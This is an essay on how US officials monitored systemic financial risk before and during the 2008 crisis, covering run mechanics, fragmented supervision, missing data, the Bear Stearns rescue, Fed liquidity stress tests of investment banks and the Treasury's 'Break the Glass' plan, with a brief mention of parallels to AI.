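# Financial systemic-risk monitoring before and after the 2008 crisis, and its lessons for AI

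## Systemic risk and who watched for it before August 2007

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some financial firms, or in some markets, spreads until the financial system can no longer serve the economy. Households and businesses then cannot borrow even for sound purposes, and savers may be unable to get their money. The United States had such a breakdown in 2007 and 2008. It began with losses on subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit histories, and ended in the worst recession since the 1930s. Officials at the Treasury and at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to work out how the collapse would spread while it was happening, with little data on the firms that mattered most.

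People who monitor systemic risk distinguish the shock, the event that starts the trouble, from the vulnerability, the existing weakness that makes it spread. Nobody can forecast most shocks, so monitors mostly look for vulnerabilities. After 2008 the United States built standing capacity for this work, meaning staff, data, models, legal powers and plans that exist before a crisis. It began stress-testing large banks, created two federal bodies and started issuing regular reports on financial stability. Market turmoil in March 2020 and several bank failures in March 2023 then tested that capacity. This history is also relevant to advanced artificial intelligence, where danger could also move quickly and private firms also hold most of the information.

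### How a firm fails, and how failure spreads

An imaginary firm has 100 dollars of assets: 10 in cash and 90 in mortgage securities, which are claims on the payments from a pool of home loans. Its owners put in 5 dollars. The firm borrowed the other 95, with 35 from long-term bonds and 60 from lenders who decide every morning whether to renew their loans. The owners' 5 dollars are its capital, the part of a firm's funding that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The firm's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, is 20 to 1. It can fail in either of the ways below.

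| | At the start | Securities lose 6% | Half the overnight lenders leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Securities | 90 | 84.6 | 65 |
| Overnight loans | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Bonds | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Capital | 5 | −0.4 | 0 |

In the middle column, homeowners have stopped paying, the securities have lost 5.40 dollars, and the firm owes more than it owns because it had too little capital to absorb the loss. In the last column, no loan has gone bad, but lenders have heard a rumour and want 30 dollars back today. The firm pays them its 10 dollars in cash and has to sell securities to raise the other 20. Buyers know that it must sell, so they offer only 80 cents on the dollar. The firm sells 25 dollars' worth of securities to get 20, and the loss of 5 wipes out its capital. It lacked liquidity, the ability to meet payments now, from cash or from assets that it can sell or borrow against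 quickly.

This rush to withdraw before others do is a run, and joining one can be rational. Nelson and Passmore describe the standard model, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983, in *Pragmatic monitoring of financial stability*, a survey of the theory and of the Federal Reserve's own practice from around 2000. In this model, a bank pays depositors in full, in order of arrival, until the money is gone. Anyone who expects the others to run therefore does best to run first, whatever the state of the bank's loans. Deposit insurance removes this motive, but it covers only deposits at banks. By the 2000s, much of American lending ran through nonbanks, which are financial firms that do not take deposits, such as investment banks, hedge funds, money market funds and insurers.

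Many nonbanks borrowed through repo. A repo is a short-term loan secured by securities, structured as a sale with a promise to buy them back. The lender might advance 95 dollars against securities worth 100. The 5-dollar difference, called the haircut, protects the lender if it has to sell the securities. If the lender demands a 20-dollar haircut the next morning, the borrower must find 15 dollars at once, as a bank must find cash when depositors rush to withdraw their money.

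Trouble spreads from firm to firm through prices and contracts. If the imaginary firm's forced sales push the market price of mortgage securities down by 6 percent, a second firm with the same balance sheet loses its capital too, even if it never dealt with the first. A company that holds 10 dollars of the failed firm's bonds and gets back 6 loses 4 dollars of its own capital. Contracts between firms are often meant to make them safer. Nelson and Passmore describe a model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale in which banks in different regions hold claims on one another as insurance against a local shortage of cash. This works when one region is short, but the claims cannot create cash for the system as a whole. When several regions draw on them together, the shortage spreads everywhere through the same links that made local crises rarer.

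Central banks can interrupt the process by lending cash against good collateral when nobody else will. Kathryn Judge, in *The First Year*, argues that such lending is usually enough when the shock comes from outside the financial system, as on September 11, 2001. If the cash shortage persists despite this lending, it is more likely that lenders cannot tell who is exposed to losses, or have good grounds to think that some firms lack capital. More cash solves neither problem, so somebody has to find out which one is causing the shortage.

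Checking firms one at a time may therefore not be enough. A supervisor who looked only at the imaginary firm could sensibly tell it to sell securities and pay down debt. But if every supervisor gives that advice in the same week, prices fall and the firms end up weaker. Supervision of single firms is called microprudential, while macroprudential work looks across the system at who holds the same assets, who owes whom, and what happens if all the firms act at once.

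### A divided watch

American regulators before the crisis did mostly microprudential work, and they split it by a firm's legal form.

| Who watched | Which firms or markets |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Companies that own banks; state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System; US branches of foreign banks |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Banks with a national charter |
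| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Other state-chartered banks; it also insures deposits |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Savings institutions and their parent companies, among them the insurance group AIG |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities dealers, mutual funds and money market funds; from 2004, five large investment banks as whole groups |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Futures markets |
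| Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee home loans |
| State insurance regulators | Insurance companies, state by state |

The five investment banks were Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They joined the SEC's programme voluntarily and reported to the SEC on the capital and liquidity of the whole group. The SEC's main job was protecting investors, so an investor-protection agency was supervising some of the largest overnight borrowers in the country. State insurance regulators checked that licensed insurers could pay their policyholders, but they did not supervise subsidiaries of the same parent company that sold derivatives.

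The President's Working Group on Financial Markets brought these agencies together. The government had set it up to study the stock market crash of October 1987, and its members were the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures commission. Nelson and Passmore write that around 2000 the principals met a few times a year and their staffs every two weeks. Members used the group to share information, and it had no examiners of its own.

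The Federal Reserve came closest to monitoring the whole financial system. Its staff tracked the gap between the yields on risky and safe bonds, the cost of trading Treasury securities, and the prices of options, which rise when investors fear large swings. They surveyed loan officers at 60 large domestic banks and 24 branches of foreign banks, bought weekly data on mutual fund flows from private vendors, and talked constantly to the 29 dealers that traded with the Fed. Nearly all of these sources reflect investors' fear only once they feel it. The staff knew much less about the positions that institutions held. Banks' balance sheets arrived quarterly and with a long lag, too late to follow a fast crisis, and data on hedge funds, insurers and pension funds arrived after a long delay or not at all.

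The events of autumn 1998 had already shown the harm that gap could do. Russia defaulted in August, and in mid-September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management revealed the size of its positions and losses. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's creditors together, and they put in new capital in return for 90 percent of the firm. From October, Federal Reserve staff in Washington sent the Board daily charts on risk and liquidity. This analysis went well enough, though the staff had to improvise it during the crisis with whatever data and people were available.

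Nelson and Passmore also wrote that, because markets look ahead, a central bank is unlikely to predict a financial crisis before traders do. That belief is reasonable for share prices, but it has a drawback as a basis for monitoring, because anyone who takes most signals from prices will be calm whenever investors are calm. Judge observes that markets looked stable and healthy until August 2007, which made it nearly impossible for policymakers to see how fragile the system had become.

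Henry Paulson, who became Treasury Secretary in the summer of 2006, distrusted the calm and told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. He thought credit had been so easy for so long that many firms were unready for one. *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009), an account by the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time, says the scenarios the staff considered included terrorist attacks, natural disasters and blackouts, the failure of a major financial institution, a large government default, huge losses at hedge funds, an energy price shock and a disorderly fall in the dollar. The staff aimed to produce a broad outline of a response to each. Paulson also revived the President's Working Group, and its agency heads began meeting regularly.

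Swagel's list includes neither a nationwide fall in house prices nor a run on repo. Paulson's frame of reference was 1998, and many people, particularly in Europe, expected hedge funds to cause the next crisis. Robert Steel, the Treasury's under secretary, came closer to the real difficulty. He reminded the staff that before September 2001 an investor could spread risk by owning office towers in different cities, but that after the attacks their returns moved together. Steel expected a financial crisis to do the same to other investments, but could not say which. The exercise got officials from different agencies used to working together, but it produced no new data on anyone's exposures.

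### What the figures showed

Eichner, Kohn and Palumbo (2010), in *Financial Statistics for the United States and the Crisis*, went back to the national accounts to see how much a diligent analyst could have found in the official statistics of the time. All three worked at the Federal Reserve, where Kohn was vice chairman.

The accounts showed a large change in household borrowing. In the 1980s and 1990s American households saved more than they invested, and so lent the rest of the economy an average of 199 billion dollars a year, in 2005 prices. From 2000 to 2007 they instead borrowed 189 billion a year, a reversal that seems to have had no precedent since the Second World War. Lending from abroad grew to 594 billion a year. In the published version of *Financial Statistics for the United States and the Crisis*, Eichner, Kohn and Palumbo (2015) add an explanation of why this raised so little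 alarm. Households were spending a growing share of their income on mortgage payments, but their homes and stocks were also gaining value. The ratio of their wealth to their income rose from 2002 to 2007, and the share of home values that owners held free of debt barely moved from 2000 to 2005. Those measures make households look prudent during a housing boom because the boom raises the value of their collateral.

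The totals did not show what the individual loans were like. More than three quarters of the subprime mortgages made from 2003 to 2007 had a low initial rate for two or three years and a higher, floating rate afterwards, so borrowers usually planned to refinance once the house had gained value. From 2005 on, the median borrower who took out a subprime loan to buy a home made no down payment. The best and possibly only record of how fast lending standards were falling was a commercial database that lenders bought to target advertisements at borrowers. In 2003, no statistical agency would have thought of collecting this data.

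Funding was even harder to see. Securities dealers reported their repo borrowing net, after subtracting what they had lent to the same counterparties against the same type of security. Netting makes sense in calm markets, but in a run the gross amount matters, because lenders may refuse to renew any of the loans. Eichner and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 trillion dollars in gross borrowing at the end of 2007, more than seven times the net figure in the official accounts. Reports on individual banks contained no warning either. Even at the end of 2007, more than 99 percent of commercial banks had capital ratios that counted as "well capitalized", according to the Federal Reserve.

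Eichner and colleagues accept this argument for collecting more data. More interestingly, they claim that a fixed list of measures becomes less useful over time, because firms manage whatever their supervisors watch. They give two historical examples.

In 1990 the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert failed after funding itself with commercial paper, which is short-term borrowing without collateral. Firms, regulators and share analysts concluded that unsecured short-term debt is dangerous, and they tracked it for the next 15 years. Dealers moved to repo, which is borrowing against collateral, and advertised the change, as Bear Stearns did in its annual report for 2006. In 1990 the collateral for repo had been almost entirely Treasury and government agency securities, which tend to gain value in a panic. By 2007, on some estimates, such securities made up about a third of it, and much of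 the rest would lose value just when a dealer needed cash. Dealers also wrongly assumed that a lender with good collateral would not care who the borrower was. Money market funds cared a great deal, and stopped lending to weak borrowers even when the collateral was good.

The other history concerns tranches, the slices into which a bank divides the payments from a pool of loans. The bottom tranche takes the first losses and pays the highest return. Traders had lost heavily on the riskiest tranches in 1987 and the early 1990s, so risk managers, rating agencies and regulators monitored how many of them a bank held. Banks made sure to sell these tranches by offering buyers generous returns. That left less of the pool's cash for the middle tranches, which became hard to sell. Several banks then pooled the middle tranches and sliced them again. Most of the resulting securities had the highest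 credit rating but yielded too little to attract many investors, so the banks kept them. Their risk managers were watching for unsold low-rated tranches, and Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS ended up with tens of billions of dollars of top-rated securities whose value depended on subprime loans.

Eichner and colleagues conclude that monitoring should have two stages. Broad statistics would first show that something had changed, though not in much detail. A specialist team would then investigate that anomaly using whatever data could explain it, including data collected for purposes other than monitoring financial stability. The weak point is the decision to move from the first stage to the second. In 2005 the broad statistics were consistent with several explanations, some of them harmless, and someone still had to be worried enough to order an investigation. The three economists acknowledge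 that better understanding would not have been enough to avert the crisis, but they think it could have reduced the damage.

### Analysis that existed

In at least three places somebody did do the detailed work before August 2007, and it changed little.

In August 2005, Lehman Brothers' mortgage analysts published a report on how securities backed by subprime loans would perform under five house-price scenarios. *Information needs of macroprudential policymaking* (Lehnert, 2014), a talk by a Federal Reserve Board economist, reproduces the scenarios and the probabilities the analysts assigned to them.

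| Scenario | House prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year for the life of the loans | 15% |
| (no name) | Rise 8% a year for the life of the loans | 15% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for 3 years, then rise 5% a year | 15% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for 3 years, then rise 5% a year | 5% |

The analysts predicted losses of between 1 and 6 percent of the money lent on the three more optimistic paths, 11.1 percent in the pessimistic case and 17.1 percent in the meltdown. By 2012 forecasters expected losses of about 22 percent on similar loans, after prices had fallen by more than the 14 percent over three years assumed in the meltdown. So the analysts understood fairly well what falling prices would do. But they gave the meltdown a 5 percent chance, so it added less than one percentage point to the expected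 loss, and an investor who priced securities on that average would hardly notice it. Analysts elsewhere remained as optimistic even after prices had turned. Lehnert lists the titles of one series of updates, which include the phrases "tentative stabilization" in February 2007, "near bottom" that September and "UGLY!" in November.

The federal housing enterprise office ran a stress test on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, estimating each firm's losses and remaining capital under a stated bad scenario, and used the result to set their required capital. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, who examined the test's model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, call the exercise a spectacular failure. The office never updated the equations or their parameters while the rule was in force, even as the mortgage market changed, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both faults led it to underpredict losses and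 require too little capital. Unlike most pre-crisis analysis, the test had legal force and produced regular results, but those results were falsely reassuring.

In the spring of 2007, Treasury economists forecast foreclosures from their past relationship to unemployment, house prices and earlier foreclosures. Using private forecasters' expectations for the economy, they told other agencies in May that the foreclosure problem would peak in 2008 and then subside. Their equations did not include loan quality. Swagel recalls that FDIC staff pointed this out and had already reported that housing was bad, was getting worse and would hurt the banks. The FDIC staff were right, as borrowers with loans from 2005 to early 2007 were defaulting within months, well before their interest rates rose, which meant that many could never have afforded the house.

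### Missing data or misplaced confidence

Stephen Golub, Ayse Kaya and Michael Reay's 2015 study, *What Were They Thinking?*, examines the pre-crisis transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Members and staff mentioned the housing boom and the new mortgage securities but were not very worried. The study gives two main reasons, which have little to do with data. The prevailing view at the Fed was that a central bank should leave asset bubbles alone and respond after they burst by cutting interest rates and supplying cash. FOMC meetings also followed a set format, with prepared statements focused on inflation and growth, so a remark about an obscure part of finance seldom led to a discussion.

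The Federal Reserve's earlier writing lends this some support. Nelson and Passmore looked back over the 1990s and found that the central bank had been wise not to act against high share prices, since doing so might have cut short a sound expansion. They also quoted Chairman Alan Greenspan on how little the 1987 crash had hurt the economy. Three interest-rate cuts and one meeting of creditors had calmed the turmoil of 1998, and the recession that followed the collapse of technology shares after 2000 was mild. An official who had lived through these episodes had decent evidence that cleaning up afterwards worked, but none of them had included a run on the firms at the centre of the financial system.

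The FOMC met to set interest rates, and supervisors who worried about banks discussed much of this elsewhere, so the lack of concern in the transcripts does not prove that no one at the Federal Reserve was worried. Still, missing data is a poor explanation for the failure to see the danger in the years up to 2006. If ignorance of the loans had been the main problem, people with loan-by-loan records should have pulled back, but Lehman Brothers, whose analysts had those records, kept buying. Lehnert, who helped reconstruct the analysts' forecasts, describes a failure of "information and imagination", and for the mortgages themselves, the failure of imagination seems to have been the larger one. Confidence also affects what data an institution looks for. Officials who expect to clean up cheaply after a crisis have little reason to pay for a specialist team to investigate an anomaly in the household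 accounts.

Missing information explains more of the failure to foresee who would be hurt and how the damage would spread. According to Lehnert, officials lacked data on firms' off-balance-sheet commitments, their holdings of liquid assets, and the concentration of risk in complex funding markets. Even someone who in 2005 had foreseen the whole fall in house prices could not have looked these up. Officials were no longer complacent once confidence in the nonbank lenders vanished in August 2007, but they still lacked information. Eichner and colleagues write that regulators by then understood some of the main parts of the nonbank system well but generally lacked a view of how the parts were linked.

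## August 2007 to August 2008: learning firm by firm

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds. Trading in subprime mortgage securities had largely stopped, and the bank could no longer value the funds. Other lenders became more cautious, and the European Central Bank immediately supplied 95 billion euros of extra cash.

Lehman Brothers failed thirteen months later. Judge's *The First Year* reconstructs the months in between, mainly from FOMC transcripts, and finds that officials diagnosed the problem fairly well early on. In September 2007 Randall Kroszner, a Federal Reserve governor, told the committee that regulators used to know where the risks were, because they were all on banks' balance sheets. Banks had since sold many of their loans, leaving "potential pockets of uncertainty". William Dudley, who ran the Fed's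 market operations in New York, said that the banks looked healthy but could not estimate how much they would soon have to take on. Many had promised cash to off-balance-sheet vehicles that held mortgage securities, and were only then finding out what those promises would cost.

Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, suggested that if missing information was the problem, the Fed should use its supervisory powers to get banks to disclose more. The Fed did not pursue the idea. In August it had cut the interest rate on loans from its discount window, where banks can borrow against collateral. Donald Kohn wanted to keep the window a "no questions asked" facility. This made sense, because a bank that expects an inspection may put off borrowing until it is too late. But the Fed also gave up a chance to learn from borrowers why they were short of cash.

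### The bond insurers

By January 2008 the committee was frightened enough to cut interest rates by three quarters of a point between scheduled meetings, and by another half point eight days later. Chairman Ben Bernanke cited research by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that, on some indicators, already ranked the episode among the five largest financial crises in industrial countries since the Second World War.

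One of the most pressing worries was a small group of bond insurers. They had traditionally guaranteed city and state bonds, and later began guaranteeing top-rated mortgage securities too. When a rating agency downgraded an insurer, banks had to mark down the securities it had guaranteed. Identifying the banks that would lose money required a list of the insurers' customers. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, asked the New York State insurance commissioner, the lead supervisor of many of these insurers. Geithner reported that the commissioner's office had very little information on "to whom they sold credit protection and on what".

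This gap is understandable, because a state insurance supervisor checks whether the company can pay its claims, and the identity of the policyholders hardly matters for that. But knowing who they are is very important for working out where the losses will go next.

The banks on the other side of the contracts knew what they had bought, and the Fed, which supervised many of them, did eventually ask. In June, Kohn (2008) told a Senate subcommittee in *Risk management and its implications for systemic risk* that supervisors were closely monitoring banks' dealings with the bond insurers. But officials had found a general weakness and treated it as a problem with one type of firm. Judge argues that the episode should have prompted them to ask which other insurers had sold such contracts to banks, and that asking could have led the Fed to AIG well before September.

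However, banks' own answers might have been poor. In January, staff presented a study of risk management at large financial firms, conducted jointly with other regulators. The weaker firms did not properly add up their off-balance-sheet exposures and relied heavily on outsiders' views of risk. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, recalled a review about a year earlier in which four big banks had concluded that a 10 to 20 percent fall in house prices would not reduce their capital. He proposed repeating the review, partly to see what the banks now thought about house prices.

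### Ninety-six hours on Bear Stearns

On March 10, 2008, the FOMC held a conference call about a new facility that would lend Treasury securities to the primary dealers, the 20 securities firms that traded with the New York Fed. Participants mentioned Bear Stearns, one of the 20, once and did not discuss its financial health. Later that week, federal regulators learned that Bear expected to file for bankruptcy the next day.

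Bear had passed its regulators' tests. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said afterwards that its capital ratio had stayed well above the 10 percent that the Fed required of a "well capitalized" bank. The SEC also required investment banks to hold enough cash to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. That rule was suited to a failure like that of Drexel Burnham Lambert, which collapsed in 1990 over its unsecured debt. According to *March to August 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011), the SEC's stress scenarios before Bear's collapse had not allowed for the loss of secured borrowing. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge, said that the agency never imagined an investment bank unable to borrow against good collateral, even Treasuries. Bear's pool of liquid assets shrank by more than 83 percent in two days as its secured (repo) lenders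 left.

The rescue took roughly 96 hours, which the U.S. Senate later examined in *Senate Hearing 110-974*. Officials had to estimate how a bankruptcy would affect other firms, and what Bear's assets were worth if the Fed was to lend against them. The Fed asked the institutions that its Board regulated how much each stood to lose if Bear failed, focusing on the large, complex banks. Geithner telephoned Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, and asked for help valuing the assets. JPMorgan Chase then bought Bear, with $29 billion of support from the New York Fed.

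This was impressive for improvised work. Within days the Fed had collected figures on exposures that it did not routinely request even from banks it examined, and hired the expertise it lacked. But the survey covered only firms under the Board's supervision, which left out the money market funds that lent to dealers through repo. It also measured only direct losses, and the Fed feared indirect ones too. Bernanke told Congress that Bear traded with thousands of firms, and that its failure could have raised doubts about the finances of some of them. A firm that could easily absorb its loss on Bear might still lose its lenders if they did not know how large that loss was.

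In late June, Fed staff still had no exact figures on how fast each kind of lender had pulled out during the run on Bear, and were waiting for a post-mortem from the SEC.

### Inside the investment banks

On the Sunday of the rescue, the Fed opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which made overnight cash loans to dealers against a wide range of securities. The Fed thus became a potential lender to four investment banks it did not supervise: Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The New York Fed and the SEC sent teams to work inside all four, and the Treasury also sent people. Until then, the SEC had never kept staff full-time in the firms it supervised.

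The teams could track the firms' cash closely. According to Kohn's testimony, the firms sent daily figures on their cash and easily sold assets, and described any trouble renewing their loans. This was the right information for catching a run in its first days.

The Fed knew much less about what the firms were worth. Arthur Angulo of the New York Fed briefed the FOMC on the programme on June 25, and the transcript shows its limits (Federal Reserve, 2008). The programme had examiners at each firm and a small staff elsewhere, but they carried out no formal examinations and had not assessed how each firm managed its risks as a whole. The firms' capital ratios looked high next to those of commercial banks, but the staff did not yet understand the models that the SEC had let the firms use to calculate them. Capital also depends on how a firm values its assets, and Angulo said that his staff were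 taking these values "at face value". For example, they had not checked Lehman's valuation of its commercial property.

The Fed's team had public reasons to look at how Lehman valued its assets. The hedge fund manager David Einhorn was betting against Lehman's shares and had questioned its valuations. Geithner later wrote that market participants could see Lehman carrying assets at 80 or 90 cents on the dollar when other firms had marked such assets down much further. The Fed's team also missed Repo 105, transactions that Lehman used to make its borrowing look smaller in its public accounts.

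The Fed and the SEC did not pool their information. The Fed later complained that the SEC had refused to hand over two reviews comparing the firms' cash positions and commercial property. The SEC replied that the reviews were unfinished drafts. Fed staff inside the firms doubted that their SEC colleagues had the background to judge the data. Cox said the Fed held back supervisory information because firms might stop talking if they feared the information would reach the SEC's enforcement lawyers. The agencies did not reach an information-sharing agreement until July, more than three months after Bear's collapse.

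Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, had already warned in March that critics could accuse the Fed of "almost lending blind". The Levy Institute's *Lending Blind*, a short 2015 reading of the 2008 transcripts, takes its title from his remark and adds that the Fed learned what collateral it had accepted from dealers only after making the loans. The word "blind" is fair for the investment banks' solvency but too strong for their cash, which the teams could see daily.

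### The run tests

The teams' most useful work was testing how each investment bank would fare in a run. They began in late March with a scenario modelled on Bear's last days, in which almost all short-term lenders leave. Angulo told the FOMC that "no one would have passed". The staff then asked whether a full run was a reasonable standard, and drew up a milder scenario that lasted thirty days and allowed no borrowing from the Fed's new facility.

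The method was simple arithmetic. Staff listed each firm's sources of short-term funding and assumed the firm would lose a certain share of each. They added other demands for cash, such as commitments that would come onto the balance sheet under stress. They then compared the total with the firm's pool of liquid assets and the credit lines it could draw from banks. In the milder scenario, lenders withdrew 20 percent of their funding against liquid bonds and 50 percent against less liquid ones. In the full-run scenario, they withdrew nearly 100 percent of both.

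A hypothetical dealer shows how much depends on these percentages. It has borrowed $100 billion against liquid securities and $60 billion against less liquid ones, and it has $45 billion in cash and bank credit lines. When it repays a loan, it gets its securities back but cannot sell them in time.

| Billions of dollars | Full run | Milder run | Milder run, dealer's own assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
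| Withdrawn from loans against liquid securities | 100 (100%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Withdrawn from loans against less liquid securities | 60 (100%) | 30 (50%) | 18 (30%) |
| Cash needed | 160 | 50 | 38 |
| Cash and bank lines available | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Result | 115 short | 5 short | 7 to spare |

In the last column the dealer has only assumed that lenders against its less liquid securities will be somewhat more patient, and it passes.

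Lehman's real results followed the same pattern. In May the New York Fed estimated that Lehman would need $84 billion more to survive the severe run and $15 billion more to survive the milder one. Lehman's own risk managers ran the milder scenario and reported $13 billion to spare, a $28 billion difference on nominally the same test. In another Fed test in June, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley appeared relatively sound, but Merrill Lynch and Lehman failed. According to the internal report, Lehman's weakness came from its overnight commercial paper and overnight repo loans against hard-to-sell assets, and Merrill did not acknowledge how low its own pool of liquid assets was.

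The move to a milder scenario, which Judge treats as a retreat, seems partly defensible. Any firm that funds long-term assets with overnight loans will fail if every lender stops lending, and Patrick Parkinson, a Fed economist, wondered at the June meeting how well ordinary banks would do on the same test. A test that every firm fails also cannot show which is weakest, whereas Lehman and Merrill stood out as weak on the milder one.

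The staff's method for setting the milder assumptions is harder to defend. They asked the four firms to describe a severe scenario, then combined the answers into a common set of numbers. When Lacker asked about this, Angulo said the staff had left the definition of "severe" somewhat to the firms. Firms that had never been through a run on repo were therefore helping to decide how bad one could be, even though they had seen Bear's three months earlier. Changing the test also did not alter the first result, that any of the four firms would fail without government help if lenders treated it as they had treated Bear.

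### Why so little followed

Judge finds no sign that the Fed, alone or with the SEC, made the firms hold more cash after these results. Officials applied some gentler pressure by discussing their findings with the firms' managers, and Treasury Secretary Paulson urged Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, to raise more money. The four parent companies' pools of liquid assets had grown since mid-March, and the investment banks sold new shares that spring, but none of this came close to covering a shortfall of $84 billion.

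The Fed's own explanation was that it lacked the authority. The SEC supervised the investment banks, and the Fed only lent to them. Geithner told the FOMC in March that the Fed could not use the terms of its loans to control how much risk these firms took. In June he argued in the Financial Times (2008) that the Fed had a broad responsibility for financial stability "not matched by direct authority".

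Officials also had a reason to go slowly, because four large firms selling assets at once to pay down debt could have weakened them all. Geithner told the committee in June that the new facilities were designed to let the investment banks carry more debt and more risk of a run than the market would otherwise allow, so they could shrink gradually.

But this also took away the pressure to shrink. On the first day of the June meeting, Dudley described Lehman as the firm under the most stress and said that many of its lenders had stayed because the Fed's facility backed it (Federal Reserve, 2008). Fuld later said that he never thought the government would let Lehman fail. Lehman reported losses totaling almost $7 billion for the second and third quarters of 2008.

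Judge believes that the Fed had more power than it admitted. In a panic, cash is scarce and the central bank controls the supply, so it can ask for something in return. Judge suggests that in January 2008 the Fed could have offered cheap loans to institutions that disclosed their direct and indirect exposure to subprime mortgages, how they valued it and what they had done to reduce it. Comparing the answers would have shown which firms had similar exposures and who had sold them protection. Judge thinks the Fed had less to lose from this than from the large rate cuts it made that month.

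Angulo's June briefing describes the Fed already doing such bargaining on a small scale, which is good evidence that it was possible. Cantor Fitzgerald, a dealer, had been borrowing about 500 million dollars a night. New York Fed staff asked for information, spent an afternoon at the firm and were uneasy about the size of the loans relative to its capital. They asked for a written plan to stop borrowing, and Cantor stopped ahead of schedule. Countrywide, the mortgage lender, wanted to keep borrowing until Bank of America completed its purchase of the company. The Fed agreed but required collateral worth about 20 percent more than the loan, up from 7 percent.

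Kohn raised the main objection at the same meeting. If the Fed is known to frown on borrowing, any firm that still borrows will look desperate, and the loans can then set off the run they were meant to prevent. Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said that Wall Street firms already saw a stigma in using the facility. Judge replies that none of the dealers seems to have protested against the monitoring, and that it seems to have caused no stigma itself. That reply is fair where the Fed asks every eligible firm for information, whether or not the firm borrows, but weaker where the Fed singles out one borrower, as it did with Cantor. Geithner defended that case as special.

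Lehman is an awkward case for Judge's argument, since the Fed obtained the important fact about the firm's cash and then required nothing of Lehman. Judge acknowledges that information does not guarantee action. The argument is much stronger for the links between firms. Judge finds little indication that the Fed ever asked other institutions about their exposure to Lehman, although it had surveyed banks about Bear within days and had six months to do the same for Lehman. The Fed could have run that survey without a new law and without forcing anyone to sell anything.

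Some staff did try to trace how a failure would spread, starting with the repo market, which had brought down Bear. In much of that market, a clearing bank, either JPMorgan Chase or BNY Mellon, stood between dealers and lenders. Each morning it returned the lenders' cash and financed the dealers itself until new overnight loans began. If it refused to do this for a dealer one morning, money market funds would be left with billions of dollars of securities that many of them could not legally keep and would have to sell into a falling market. Jamie Dimon, who ran JPMorgan, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had not fully grasped his bank's risk in this business until Bear's crisis.

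In July Fed officials circulated a plan to replace the clearing bank's daytime loans if the bank pulled out, but they never put it into effect. Parkinson argued at first that the overnight facility made the plan unnecessary. A week later he pointed out that much of Lehman's collateral did not qualify for that facility. In August he wrote that staff had given considerable thought to repo but were still at the "early stages" of assessing what would happen if an investment bank's derivatives counterparties closed out their contracts. A year into the crisis, how well Fed officials understood each channel depended largely on whether it had already caused trouble.

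### The "Break the Glass" plan

The Treasury had meanwhile prepared for the possibility that loans would not be enough. In April Paulson took two advisers, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, to see Bernanke and show him a paper called "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", as McCormick (2023) recounts in *Break the Glass*. Kashkari later described it as ten pages with perhaps six or eight ideas and "No details, just concepts". Swagel lists four options that the Treasury had first written down in March:

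- buy troubled assets from financial institutions;
- insure those assets against further losses;
- put government capital directly into the institutions;
- greatly expand federally guaranteed refinancing of mortgages, so that fewer borrowers default and the securities gain value.

The first three would have moved the firms' losses to the taxpayer or given the firms more capital to absorb them. The fourth was meant to reduce the losses. All four needed money or powers that only Congress could provide, and the Treasury did not ask for them. Swagel writes that officials saw little prospect of approval. They thought Congress would act only once Paulson and Bernanke could testify that a disaster was imminent, and they knew that acting so late might not prevent it. Relations between the Democratic leadership and the White House were bad, and few members of Congress wanted to vote to help banks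 or borrowers who had bought houses they could not afford.

Swagel was a participant, and he concedes that readers will find his account defensive. He is probably right that Congress would have refused the money, but it is less clear that it would have refused everything. After Bear Stearns collapsed, Cox said publicly that the regulatory framework was dangerously out of date, and Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, said that investment banks should face the same kind of supervision as commercial banks. According to Judge, no official from the Fed or the Treasury pushed for immediate reform. That summer, once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were visibly in trouble, Congress did pass a law that allowed the government to take them over.

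The plan was still useful because it gave officials a starting point in September. Over the summer, the Treasury had developed it into a proposal to spend up to 500 billion dollars on mortgage securities and other hard-to-sell assets. But officials could not tell from a list of concepts which option was best, how to price the assets or which firms should qualify. To answer those questions, they would have needed the loss estimates that the Fed's teams were not making.

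### A divided committee

At the FOMC's June meeting, Bernanke said that systemic risk was "in abeyance" and that there was perhaps too much confidence in the Fed's ability to contain a crisis. When the committee met again on August 5, consumer prices were rising at almost 5 percent a year, and several members wanted to turn their attention to inflation. The transcript shows that members disagreed about whether the financial danger had passed (Federal Reserve 2008).

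James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Fed, argued that the level of systemic risk had dropped "dramatically and possibly to zero". He defined systemic risk as the danger that the sudden failure of one firm would shock healthy firms so badly that they failed too. He said this could happen only if the failure came as a surprise, and after a year of turmoil it no longer would, because firms knew that those they dealt with might default and had protected themselves. He thought some firms might well fail in the coming weeks or months, but that they would not cause healthy ones to fail.

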